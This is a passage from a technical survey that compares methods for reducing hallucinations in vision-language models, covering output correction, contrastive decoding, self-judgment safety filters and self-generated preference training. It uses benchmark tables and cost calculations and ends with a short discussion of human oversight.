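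The benchmark tables for mDPO, RE-ALIGN, DA-DPO and Yang's self-judgment method give a single score per method and test, so these studies largely don't measure how much scores vary between repeated runs. DPO's scores change erratically with $\beta$, which is a reason to suspect that they would also vary between runs, but testing this would require repeating the runs.

Computing time is a poor reason not to check results by repeating the tuning. Yang and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B in six hours on one A100 processor. Five such runs would take 30 processor hours and cost about $60, assuming a price of $2 per hour.

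## Correcting outputs after training

Output correction doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't erase existing skills the way preference tuning sometimes does. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call such methods "parameter-frozen" in *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment*.

Some of these methods revise the model's answer after it is finished, while others steer the model as it writes. Revision methods need only the image and the answer, so they also work with closed models, but they have to find the errors, usually with help from other models. Steering often needs no second model, but it requires the model's score for each possible next token, which isn't available for many closed models.

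### Revising a finished answer

Woodpecker, which Yin, Fu and colleagues introduced in *Woodpecker* (2023), checks an answer with outside models and then rewrites it. Suppose a photograph shows a man in a grey hat with one dog, and a model writes "A man in a black hat walks two dogs." The correction takes five steps:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo picks out the main objects: the man, the hat and the dogs.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo writes questions about them, such as how many dogs there are and what colour the hat is.
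3. The object detector Grounding DINO finds and counts the objects. BLIP-2, an older vision-language model, answers the other questions from the image.
4. The method turns the results into short statements, such as "There is 1 dog" and "The hat is grey".
5. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrites the sentence to agree with the statements. It also adds each object's coordinates, so that a reader can check the correction against the image.

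HalluciDoctor filters training data in much the same way, but it checks each text once, before training. Woodpecker repeats the work for every answer.

The developers tested Woodpecker on four models from 2023. The table shows accuracy on 300 yes-or-no questions from POPE's hardest setting.

| Model | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73.3% | 80.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 55.0% | 82.3% |
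| mPLUG-Owl | 56.3% | 81.0% |
| Otter | 66.7% | 83.0% |

Models get nearly the same score after correction, however well they did before it. When the question is whether an object is present, the object detector Grounding DINO in effect supplies the answer, so the corrected score mostly measures the detector. A model already as good as the detector has little to gain. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.6% in this setting without correction, although its questions differed from those behind the corrected scores.

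Correction also made LLaVA miss more objects. In POPE's easiest setting, the share of present objects that it confirmed fell from 84.0% to 78.7%.

LURE trains MiniGPT-4 to rewrite answers that contain hallucinations, instead of calling several ready-made tools. Yang and colleagues, who developed the self-judgment method, list LURE as needing fine-tuning but no external tool. However, when LURE corrects another model's answers, MiniGPT-4 is itself an outside resource.

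### Steering the model as it writes

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) is meant to cancel the text prior. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the model the original image and a copy covered in random noise. The noise hides visual detail, so the model falls back on what it expects from words. In one example, which uses a photograph of a black banana, "black" becomes less likely as the noise increases, and the model favours "yellow" and "green".

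VCD subtracts the noisy prediction from the clear one:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{VCD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(w \mid I) - \alpha\,\ell(w \mid I')$$

Here $\ell(w \mid I)$ is the logit of token $w$, the score the model gives it before the softmax step. $I$ is the original image, $I'$ is the noisy copy, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Leng and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$. The table shows invented logits for the banana, as if the model could choose between only two words.

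| | Logit of "black" | Logit of "yellow" | Probability of "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Noisy image | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12% |
| After VCD | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 2 × 2.5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 73% |

The correction works here because the noise lowered "black" and left "yellow" unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, give the general condition. If $\Delta_w = \ell(w \mid I) - \ell(w \mid I')$ is the amount by which the noise lowers a word's logit, then VCD changes the lead of word $A$ over word $B$ by

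$$\alpha\,(\Delta_A - \Delta_B)$$

If the noise had lowered both logits to 1.5, $\Delta$ would have been 0.5 for "black" and 1.0 for "yellow", and VCD would have reduced the probability of "black" from 38% to 27%. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) describes real images where the noise fails to trigger a hallucination, so the subtraction can make the correct answer less likely.

Subtraction can also promote words that make no sense in the sentence. VCD therefore excludes any token whose probability given the original image is less than $\beta$ times that of the most likely token. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, if the most likely token has a probability of 60%, VCD excludes every token below 6%.

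Neither VCD nor OPERA needs extra training or an outside model. OPERA penalizes the model for relying too heavily on a few earlier tokens that summarize the text so far, and it can go back and choose again. HALC searches for the part of the image that a word refers to, uses it to correct the word, and favors candidate texts that match the image. It probably needs outside vision models for both steps, since locating objects normally requires a detector and matching text to images requires a model such as CLIP.

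### Results on three models

Yang and colleagues compared these methods on 500 COCO photographs. The table shows CHAIR_S, the share of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the photograph. The baseline is greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.4% | 29.0% | 23.1% |
| Woodpecker | 17.5% | 28.0% | 20.0% |
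| LURE | 18.0% | 31.0% | 16.4% |
| VCD | 20.7% | 25.8% | 25.5% |
| OPERA | 26.4% | 26.0% | 18.6% |
| HALC | 15.9% | 27.2% | 21.1% |

A different method did best on each model. OPERA lowered the rate on mPLUG-Owl2 by 4.5 points but raised it on LLaVA-1.5 by 4 points, or 20 of the 500 descriptions. LURE and VCD also each made one model worse. Only Woodpecker and HALC helped all three, and on InstructBLIP they improved only five and nine descriptions, respectively. The effect of these methods therefore depends on the starting model, as it does with preference tuning.

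The results also depend on the measure. FaithScore is the share of an answer's factual claims that are correct, including claims about attributes and relations. OPERA raised LLaVA-1.5's FaithScore from 84.6 to 88.4, more than Woodpecker or HALC did, even though it had the worst CHAIR_S score on that model. OPERA may have added some false objects while getting more of the other details right.

### Filters for unsafe answers

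Output correction can also target safety. When ECSO detects an unsafe answer, it replaces the image with a text description and has the model answer again. The idea is that the language model's safety training works better on text than on pictures.

Yang and colleagues tested ECSO on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests with images. Averaged over six categories, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 73.1% to 34.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 84.6% to 44.9% for mPLUG-Owl2. For mPLUG-Owl2, the rate fell from 94.8% to 22.7% on requests about illegal activity but only from 88.5% to 86.3% on requests about privacy.

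The team also ran ECSO on safe answers to see how many it would flag by mistake. It flagged none from LLaVA-1.5 or mPLUG-Owl2, but 14.6% of those from InstructBLIP. The 14.6% error rate matters because most people ask for nothing harmful. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful and the other 9,900 all received safe answers, a filter with this error rate would wrongly flag about 1,445 answers, more than 14 for every harmful request.

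### The cost of every answer

Yang and colleagues also timed several methods on a short version of the CHAIR test. They don't say what each time covers, but it is presumably one description.

| Method | Time | Extra training | Outside model at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.1 seconds | No | None |
| Tuning with POVID | 1.2 seconds | Yes | None |
| LURE | 3.9 seconds | Yes | MiniGPT-4 |
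| VCD | 9.9 seconds | No | None |
| OPERA | 12.5 seconds | No | None |

VCD runs the model twice for each token, which should roughly double the time. In the test it took nine times as long, so some of the delay probably comes from how the test's software implements the method. Even so, a corrected model answers more slowly than a tuned one, which is almost as fast as an untuned model.

The comparison doesn't include how long Woodpecker takes. Each correction requires at least three requests to GPT-3.5-turbo, one run of the detector, and an answer from BLIP-2 to every question about an attribute. This wait is awkward in a chat because the user can't read the answer as the model writes it.

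Revisers also need more memory. At two bytes per parameter, LLaVA-1.5-7B takes up about 14 gigabytes. The version of BLIP-2 that Woodpecker uses contains a language model with 11 billion parameters, which takes up about 22 gigabytes, so the checker is larger than the model it corrects. VCD needs no second set of parameters, but it has to store intermediate results for two versions of the image.

Since correction adds to the cost of every answer, it eventually costs more than a single training run. The two costs are equal after

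$$N = \frac{\text{training time}}{\text{added time per answer}}$$

answers. Yang's six-hour tuning run took 21,600 seconds on one processor. VCD added 8.8 seconds per answer. If both ran on the same kind of processor,

$$N = \frac{21{,}600}{8.8} \approx 2{,}450$$

After about 2,450 answers, VCD would have used more computing time than the training run.

That sum leaves out producing the training data. With data collection included, RLAIF-V took 432 processor hours, which VCD would match after about 177,000 answers. A service that produces 100,000 answers a day would reach that number in less than two days, and VCD would continue to add about 244 processor hours a day, or roughly $490 at $2 per hour. Processing many answers at once would reduce the processor time per answer, so VCD would take more answers to reach the same total.

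Correction therefore makes most sense for a developer who has few users, can't retrain the model, or needs extra checks only on certain answers.

### Does contrastive decoding work?

Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised the F1 score on POPE, which combines precision and recall, by up to 7.4 points. They compared it with direct sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. That is a weak baseline for yes-or-no questions, because a model that gives "no" a probability of 91% will still sometimes answer "yes".

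VCD's cut-off removes many of these accidents. Yin, Si and Wang give the example of a photograph without a mobile phone, for which LLaVA-1.5-7B gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The cut-off is a tenth of the higher probability, or 9.12%, so it excludes "yes" and the model always answers correctly, without any help from the contrast with the noisy image.

On POPE questions about photographs from GQA, the cut-off alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3% in the hardest setting, and full VCD raised it to 76.4%. In the easiest setting, the cut-off accounted for 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain, so the contrast may have contributed something there.

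But VCD also makes the model answer "yes" more often. On COCO photographs in POPE's easiest setting, where half the correct answers are "yes", LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding said "yes" only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised that share to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. A crude rule that changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close beat VCD on these questions, with 89.6% accuracy. On the hardest GQA questions, where the model already said "yes" too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

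VCD did worse on tests where this shift doesn't raise the score. On one of the team's 2023 models, again with greedy decoding, it raised CHAIR_S from 21.6% to 25.4% and lowered the perception score on MME from 1,475 to 1,390. Yang and colleagues had found that VCD slightly improved CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5, so even the direction of the effect varies between studies.

### Tests on newer models

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two 2025 models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They also tested SID, which makes its contrast by keeping only the least informative parts of the image. The table shows CHAIR_S for 500 COCO photographs.

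| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding, which is simpler and faster, beat both methods on every model. The contrast did especially badly on Qwen2.5-VL. VCD adds it to the cut-off, and this raised the rate from 23.5% to 28.8%. VCD also raised the logits of 51.1% of the false objects in Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions but only 37.5% of the real ones, the opposite of what it should do.

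The team then replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size. LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S was 51.4% with the random numbers and 57.2% with VCD. VCD doesn't seem to contribute information to descriptions about which objects are in the picture.

Chen and colleagues were less negative about contrastive decoding in general. They removed the cut-off, gave models 2,000 photographs with five possible objects each, and measured how often the contrast favoured the real objects. On questions with one correct answer, VCD favoured the real object only 41.6% of the time for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. SID favoured it 74.7% of the time and raised accuracy to 81.5%. AvisC, which alters the image's internal representation according to the model's attention, favoured it 98.3% of the time and raised accuracy to 83.1%.

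A stronger contrast helps only if it usually shifts the output toward the correct answer. Tripling the contrast strength $\alpha$ raised AvisC's accuracy to 87.2% but lowered SID's to 77.2% and VCD's to 63.3%.

These results don't necessarily contradict Bendre's. SID improved the choice among five objects, yet it still did worse than greedy decoding in full descriptions. The accuracy figures also come from sampling, which leaves more room for improvement. The evidence for a real effect is strongest for AvisC, which made LLaVA-1.5-7B confirm more of the objects that were present and fewer of those that were absent on POPE. But Chen and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023.

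The results above for Woodpecker, LURE, OPERA, HALC and ECSO also come from 2023 models. Woodpecker should improve newer models less, because its checkers, Grounding DINO and BLIP-2, can correct a model only where they are more accurate than it is. A developer could use stronger checkers, but would have to pay to run them on every answer.

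## Training signals produced by the model itself

A vision-language model can be better at spotting a false sentence than at avoiding one. If it is, a developer can have the model label its own answers and then train it on those labels, without using human labelers or a stronger model. Such a label or score is called a self-generated signal. Methods that use these signals differ mainly in how the model judges its answers and how much outside information it gets while judging.

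### SIMA: choosing between two answers

SIMA, by Wang and colleagues, builds and uses each preference pair in three steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt twice. One answer comes from greedy decoding and the other from random sampling.
2. The same model receives the image, the question, a reference answer and both of its own answers. It compares the two, writes its reasons and names the better one.
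3. DPO trains the model to prefer that answer to the other.

The instructions for the second step list three criteria: whether an answer correctly describes the objects, their attributes, and the relationships between them. They also include two worked examples so that the model copies the output format.

In one case from the paper, LLaVA-1.5-7B described a fruit market twice, and one answer mentioned a mobile phone that wasn't in the reference answer. Without the three criteria, the model identified the extra phone but still chose that answer. With the criteria, it chose the other one, but its reasoning included the false claim that the reference answer didn't mention a backpack.

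| Measure | 7B, original | 7B, SIMA | 13B, original | 13B, SIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 50.8% | 40.9% | 48.6% | 45.8% |
| CHAIR_I (lower is better) | 11.7% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 10.6% |
| MM-Hal | 2.04 | 2.30 | 2.19 | 2.41 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.4 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| MMBench | 64.3 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| VisWiz | 50.0 | 54.4 | 53.6 | 55.5 |

Both versions of LLaVA-1.5 improved on all of these measures, but CHAIR_S fell by 9.9 points for the smaller model and only 2.8 for the larger.

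Wang and colleagues also tried using the reference answer as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. This lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's CHAIR_S only to 47.3%, and its MM-Hal score fell to 2.00. The reference answers were more useful for judging the model's own answers than as text to imitate, which fits the argument for on-policy data.

To check the judge, the developers picked the better answer in 500 pairs themselves. LLaVA-1.5-7B agreed with them 89.8% of the time with the three criteria and 78.2% without them, while GPT-4V agreed 95.6% of the time. The developers chose the second answer in 317 pairs, so a judge that always picked the second would have agreed with them 63% of the time. Dropping the criteria barely affected CHAIR_S after training (41.5%), but it removed most of the gain on MM-Hal.

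The reference answer may contribute more to the judge's accuracy than the criteria do. LLaVA-1.5-13B did no better than chance on Multimodal RewardBench, where it had no reference answer to compare with. None of SIMA's ablations (tests that remove one part of a method) removes the reference answer, so it is unclear how much of the judge's accuracy came from the model itself.

### Debiased self-judgment

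Yang and colleagues' method doesn't use a reference answer. It gives the model an image and one sentence the model wrote about it, then asks whether the description is accurate. The score is the sum of the logits for "Yes" and "yes", so the model doesn't have to write a verdict.

A high score may reflect the text prior instead of the image. The method therefore asks the same question without the image and subtracts part of the result:

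$$S = (1+\alpha)\,q - \alpha\,q_0$$

Here $q$ is the score with the image, $q_0$ is the score without it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Visual contrastive decoding applies the same formula to every possible next word instead of once per sentence. In the invented example below, a photograph shows a plate with a toy car next to it, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| Sentence | With the image | Without the image | Debiased score |
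|---|---|---|---|
| "A fork lies next to the plate." (false) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2 × 3.0 − 3.5 = 2.5 |
| "A toy car lies next to the plate." (true) | 2.8 | 1.5 | 2 × 2.8 − 1.5 = 4.1 |

With the image alone, the false sentence scores higher, because forks usually do lie next to plates. The correction reverses the order.

The formula can also be written as $S = q + \alpha(q - q_0)$, so it raises the scores of sentences that the image makes more likely. This can rank a false sentence above a true one. Suppose the toy car looks a little like a mouse, and the model gives "A mouse sits next to the plate" a score of 1.5 with the image and −2.0 without it. The debiased score is 5.0, higher than that of the true sentence, even though the mouse sentence had the lowest score of the three with the image.

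Yang and colleagues tested the basic idea by having models describe 500 COCO photographs and comparing the uncorrected scores with FaithScore. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the descriptions in the same order, was 0.67 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.63 for InstructBLIP and 0.75 for mPLUG-Owl2, so the models' own confidence is informative about accuracy.

Scores with and without the image had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.37. The developers treat this as evidence of bias towards text, but even a perfect judge would probably show some correlation, because claims that sound unlikely are more often false. The ablations are a better test of whether the correction helps.

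### Using the score to write and to train

During decoding, the model generates five versions of the next sentence, keeps the one with the highest debiased score, and repeats this until the description is complete. The table shows CHAIR_S for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| How the model chooses each sentence | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, without candidates | 22.4% |
| Random choice among five candidates | 24.4% |
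| Highest score with the image | 19.0% |
| Highest debiased score | 15.2% |

The correction contributed 3.8 of the 9.2 points between random choice and the full method. The full method lowered CHAIR_S from 29.0% to 20.1% on InstructBLIP and from 23.1% to 14.2% on mPLUG-Owl2. These rates are lower than any that Woodpecker, LURE, VCD, OPERA or HALC achieved on the three models in the same test. Each description took 3.5 seconds, about three times as long as with greedy decoding but much less time than with VCD.

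The same score can supply preference pairs:

1. The model proposes candidates for each sentence. The highest-scoring one goes into the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one into the rejected answer.
2. The model judges each finished answer as a whole. The method removes preferred answers that the model calls incorrect and rejected answers that it calls correct.
3. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs.

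| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 14.9% | 85.9 |
| Without the correction for text bias | 30.2% | 9.1% | 86.7 |
| Without the check of whole answers | 28.9% | 7.7% | 86.7 |
| Full method | 27.1% | 6.9% | 87.1 |

Training on only 6,000 examples reduced CHAIR_S by 21.7 points. Without the correction, the reduction was still 18.6 points, so most of the gain from training came from the model's plain "yes". With 10,000 examples, CHAIR_S fell slightly further, to 25.8%. The paper claims better results than all rival methods, but its comparison lists RLAIF-V, which uses labels from a much larger model, at 21.2%.

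Yang and colleagues also turned the score into a safety filter. The model judges whether each sentence it has written is harmful. The threshold is the highest score of any sentence in 1,000 safe answers, rounded up slightly. If a sentence scores above the threshold, the method starts a refusal and the model completes it with a reason. On MM-SafetyBench, the method cut the rate of unsafe answers to 19.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and 24.7% for mPLUG-Owl2, compared with 34.6% and 44.9% with ECSO.

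The filter flagged none of the safe answers in a separate test, partly because the developers had set the threshold above the scores of every safe sentence in a similar sample. A harder test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest. The correction for text bias had little effect, lowering LLaVA-1.5's rate from 16.5% to 14.8% in the ablation. The same method's rate was 19.3% in the main comparison, so the two experiments differ by more than the correction's effect.

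### RLAIF-V with the model as its own labeler

Yu and colleagues also used RLAIF-V, which checks answers claim by claim, to train OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, on labels it produced itself.

| Measure | OmniLMM | After self-labelled training | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: answers with a false object | 19.4% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| Human check: answers with any hallucination | 52.7% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
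| MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate | 36.5% | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| AMBER: accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| MMStar | 39.7 | 40.9 | 50.4 |

This is the strongest evidence that a model can reduce its own hallucinations without a better labeler. The model hallucinated less than GPT-4V on three of the four hallucination measures, though GPT-4V remained far ahead on MMStar, the general test.

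The run took slightly more computing time than the one that used a larger labeler and trained a smaller model. Collecting the data took 50 hours on eight A100 processors and training took another eight hours, for a total of 464 processor hours.

The resulting pairs also helped models that hadn't written the answers. Training LLaVA-1.5 and two smaller models on OmniLMM's first-round pairs reduced hallucination in all of them, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM. This partly conflicts with the on-policy argument, although models that hallucinate more at the start also have more room to improve.

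After training, the model can also score its own answers with the reward from the DPO loss, which Yu and colleagues divide by the number of tokens $T$:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x)}$$

The model writes several answers and the method keeps the one with the highest $r(y)$. With 16 answers per prompt, the share with any hallucination in the human check fell further, from 35.6% to 29.5%, but the developer has to generate 16 answers for every one that a user reads. In a test that applied the reward to 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the selected answers were 7.7 words shorter than average without dividing the reward by length and 3.9 words longer with the division.

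### Other ways to make the pairs

CSR ranks the model's answers with CLIP. Tan, Cao and colleagues point out in *Beyond Human Data* that CLIP tends to prefer answers that mention more objects. In their example, "Giraffe" scores 0.276 and "Giraffe and zebras in a forest" scores 0.325. This preference helps when the question is which animals are in the forest, but not when it concerns only the giraffe.

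Bias-driven hallucination sampling, by Amirloo and colleagues, generates only the rejected answer. It blocks part of the model's access to the image by masking attention, the mechanism through which the language model uses image features. The model then relies on its text prior and makes the kind of mistake it would make naturally. The preferred answer guides generation, so most of the text stays the same. A small model that compares sentence meanings then checks that the two answers differ in content, not just wording.

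POVID had used a similar idea, adding noise to the image and having the model predict one word at a time. Amirloo and colleagues found that this could corrupt one word of a two-word name, producing nonsense that the model would be unlikely to write anyway.

SENA, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, starts from images alone:

1. The model writes a question about an image, then checks whether the image can answer it. If there is no phone in the picture, for example, the model has to replace a question about what the phone is for.
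2. It answers this question and a general request for a description. It then uses the description to improve both answers, which become the preferred ones.
3. It answers again from a copy of the image with heavy noise, which gives the rejected answers.
4. Training combines DPO with an extra term that makes the improved description more likely.

Training reduced hallucinations much less without the question check, the improvement step and the extra term. Before training, 35.1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on AMBER contained a hallucination. One round of training lowered the rate to 34.4% without these three parts and to 25.2% with them. Three rounds with them lowered it to 20.5%.

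Tan and colleagues also tested the models that other teams had released:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B tuned with | AMBER: answers with a hallucination | AMBER: objects covered | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 35.1% | 51.8% | 59.6 |
| SIMA | 26.1% | 47.4% | 60.1 |
| CSR | 16.9% | 45.0% | 65.7 |
| SENA | 20.5% | 49.4% | 67.4 |
| RLAIF-V, larger labeler | 16.0% | 50.2% | 62.8 |

SIMA and CSR lowered hallucination partly by making the model mention less. RLAIF-V, which uses an outside labeler, had the lowest hallucination rate and the smallest loss of coverage. These results come from a competitor's tests and don't always match the original ones. For example, RLAIF-V's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions was 54.2% here but 76.8% in its developers' tests.

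### A test on newer models

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Paths*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B with SPIRAL, a method for the narrow problem of reading long texts that have been turned into page images. Such images can save computing time because they use fewer tokens, in this case about 8,100 instead of 20,700, but models read them much less reliably than ordinary text. Changing only the font, spacing and colours lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's retrieval score from 83.7 to 60.1 in one test.

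SPIRAL uses the model's behaviour on ordinary text as the training signal for its behaviour on page images. In one version, the model writes an answer $y$ from the page images, and training compares its predictions for each token with those it would make from the text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p_{\mathrm{image}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{text}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\big]$$

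The other version is ordinary DPO, with the answer from text as preferred and the answer from page images as rejected. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on VTCBench, a benchmark for this use of images.

| Input and training | Finding information | Reasoning | Memory | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, original model | 99.2 | 37.3 | 30.4 | 55.6 |
| Page images, original model | 74.5 | 6.0 | 24.9 | 35.1 |
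| Page images, token-by-token training | 89.3 | 40.7 | 32.0 | 54.0 |
| Page images, DPO | 83.0 | 44.2 | 34.1 | 53.8 |

InternVL3.5-8B's overall score also improved, from 13.5 to 22.6 with token-by-token training and to 20.3 with DPO. So self-generated signals can still produce large gains on models from 2025.

For reasoning and memory, Qwen3-VL-8B ended up with higher scores on page images than it originally had on text. The signal from text can't fully explain this, and practice probably contributed, because the training data covered the same three kinds of task as the benchmark. Gains were smaller on tests outside the training tasks. On one of these, 2Wiki, DPO raised the score from 40.9 to 48.2, about half of the way to the 56.2 for ordinary text. Supervised training on the answers from text lowered it to 36.3.

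SPIRAL has an advantage over the other methods because the text contains everything on the page in a form the model handles well. A photograph has no exact text version, so the result is weak evidence about whether Qwen3-VL could find mistakes in its own description of a kitchen.

### What still comes from outside

| Method | Images and questions | Answers from outside | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
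| SIMA | LLaVA's instruction data | Reference answers for the judge | None |
| Debiased self-judgment | Existing images and questions | None | None |
| RLAIF-V, self-labelled | Public datasets | None | Llama 3 8B, trained on output from Llama 3 70B |
| CSR | Existing images and questions | None | CLIP |
| Bias-driven hallucination sampling | Existing images and questions | Preferred answers | A sentence-comparison model |
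| SENA | Images from LLaVA's training data and a fixed list of description requests | None | None |
| SPIRAL | Books and synthetic conversations | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the conversations |

Several papers overstate how independent their methods are of outside models and data. The SIMA preprint says that its method eliminates the need for external models or data, but the method uses reference answers. Wang and colleagues defend this by noting that LLaVA had already trained on those answers, which means only that SIMA needs no new data. In RLAIF-V's self-labelled run, a separate language model still split the responses into claims. The labeler was also a version of OmniLMM without RLHF, so it is slightly inaccurate to say that the model labelled itself. The SPIRAL paper says that its method requires no external teachers, but 54,000 of its 115,000 training samples are conversations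 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Debiased self-judgment and SENA come closest to tuning without outside resources, but they still start from a model that learned to follow instructions from text generated by GPT models. LLaVA-1.5 can answer "Is the description accurate?" because of that earlier training.

Outside labels can also influence a method through its settings. SIMA trains its 13-billion-parameter model for one pass through the data because more passes led to overfitting. The model's MM-Vet score rose from 36.1 to 38.3 after one pass but was down to 35.9 after three. Detecting this required a benchmark with outside answers, because the model's own preference labels stayed the same throughout.

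### Errors the model cannot find

A model that judges its own answers uses the same vision encoder to write an answer and to judge it. If the encoder doesn't preserve the difference between a clock showing 3:10 and one showing 3:15, the model will probably misread the clock both when it answers and when it checks the answer.

The two answers in a pair can also share a mistake. In SIMA's fruit market example, both answers mention oranges, but the reference answer doesn't. If the image has no oranges, choosing either answer wouldn't teach the model to leave them out. When the model judged the pair using the three criteria, it even listed the oranges among the strengths of the answer it preferred.

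Suppose a model makes a certain mistake with probability $p$ each time it answers, and its judgment is right with probability $j$ when only one of two answers contains the mistake. The share of pairs that push training in the right direction, minus the share that push it in the wrong one, is

$$2p(1-p)(2j-1)$$

If the chance $p$ that an answer contains the mistake is 0.9, both answers contain it in 81% of pairs, and only 18% provide a useful contrast, with the mistake in just one answer. If the model judges those contrasting pairs correctly 80% of the time ($j = 0.8$), correct preferences outnumber wrong ones by 10.8 per 100 pairs. If it usually misjudges this mistake, so that $j$ is 0.3, wrong preferences outnumber correct ones by 7.2 per 100 pairs, and training makes the mistake more common. The mistakes that a model makes most consistently are therefore the hardest to remove this way.

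Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that at least one avoids a shared mistake. If each answer has a probability of $p = 0.9$ of containing the mistake, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent answers avoids it. More varied answers should help too. When Wang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 0.8, the 7-billion-parameter model's MM-Hal score after training rose from 2.11 to 2.30, though CHAIR_S didn't improve.

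Neither remedy helps if the judge is wrong. Yang and colleagues found incorrect answers among their preferred data and correct ones among the rejected, even after correcting for text bias. To fix this, they asked the same model again about the whole answer, which lowered CHAIR_S by only 1.8 points. In the Apple team's experiment, LLaVA 1.6-7B gained almost nothing from labelling its own answers.

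In RLAIF-V's self-labelled run, where OmniLMM labelled its own answers, false objects fell by 77%, but the share of answers with any hallucination fell by only 32%. This gap is consistent with blind spots in the model's labelling. OmniLMM may be better at checking whether an object is present than at checking a number, a position or a line of reasoning. However, the run with a larger labeller left a similar gap, so self-labelling isn't the only possible cause.

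### Repeated rounds

If training improves the judge as well as the answers, a developer could repeat the process and keep gaining. So far the gains have levelled off quickly. SIMA lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's CHAIR_S from 48.6% to 45.8% in the first round, and the next two rounds left it at 45.3% and 45.4%. Tan and colleagues report a plateau after three rounds of SENA:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B with SENA | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
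|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER: answers with a hallucination | 35.1% | 25.2% | 23.3% | 20.5% |
| AMBER: objects covered | 51.8% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| MMHal-Bench score | 1.90 | 2.28 | 2.40 | 2.33 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 59.6 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| MMBench | 64.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 64.8 |

Hallucination kept falling on AMBER, but so did the share of objects the model mentioned. The losses are small but all in the same direction, as one would expect if the model learns to avoid errors by saying less.

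These experiments stopped after three rounds and RLAIF-V's after four, so they can't rule out worse drift later. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training on self-generated data may reinforce biases the model learned from its original training data. A plateau is easy to detect with an outside benchmark, but a growing bias might go unnoticed if no benchmark measures it.

### Human oversight

When the model both writes and labels the answers, a developer can complete the process without anyone reading the data. Yang and colleagues concede that relying less on human annotation raises concerns about a lack of oversight, and that the model's judgments may not match human ethical standards. They want people to remain involved, particularly in healthcare, law and education.

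The concern is more serious for safety than for hallucinated objects. A model that judges its own answers for harm applies whatever standard it learned earlier, whereas whether a photograph contains a fork doesn't depend on anyone's values. With the self-judgment filter, mPLUG-Owl2 still gave unsafe answers to 31.2% of the privacy requests in MM-SafetyBench. That rate is far lower than with ECSO, but the model has no way to detect the unsafe answers it missed.

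A developer can restore some oversight by having people check a sample of the model's labels. At LLaVA-RLHF's price of 30 cents per comparison, checking 500 comparisons would cost $150. If people agree with the model about 90% of the time, a sample of that size would measure the agreement rate to within about 3 percentage points. But it would probably miss a harmful judgment that occurs once in several thousand answers.

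## Using less outside input: selected labels, rubrics and checkable answers

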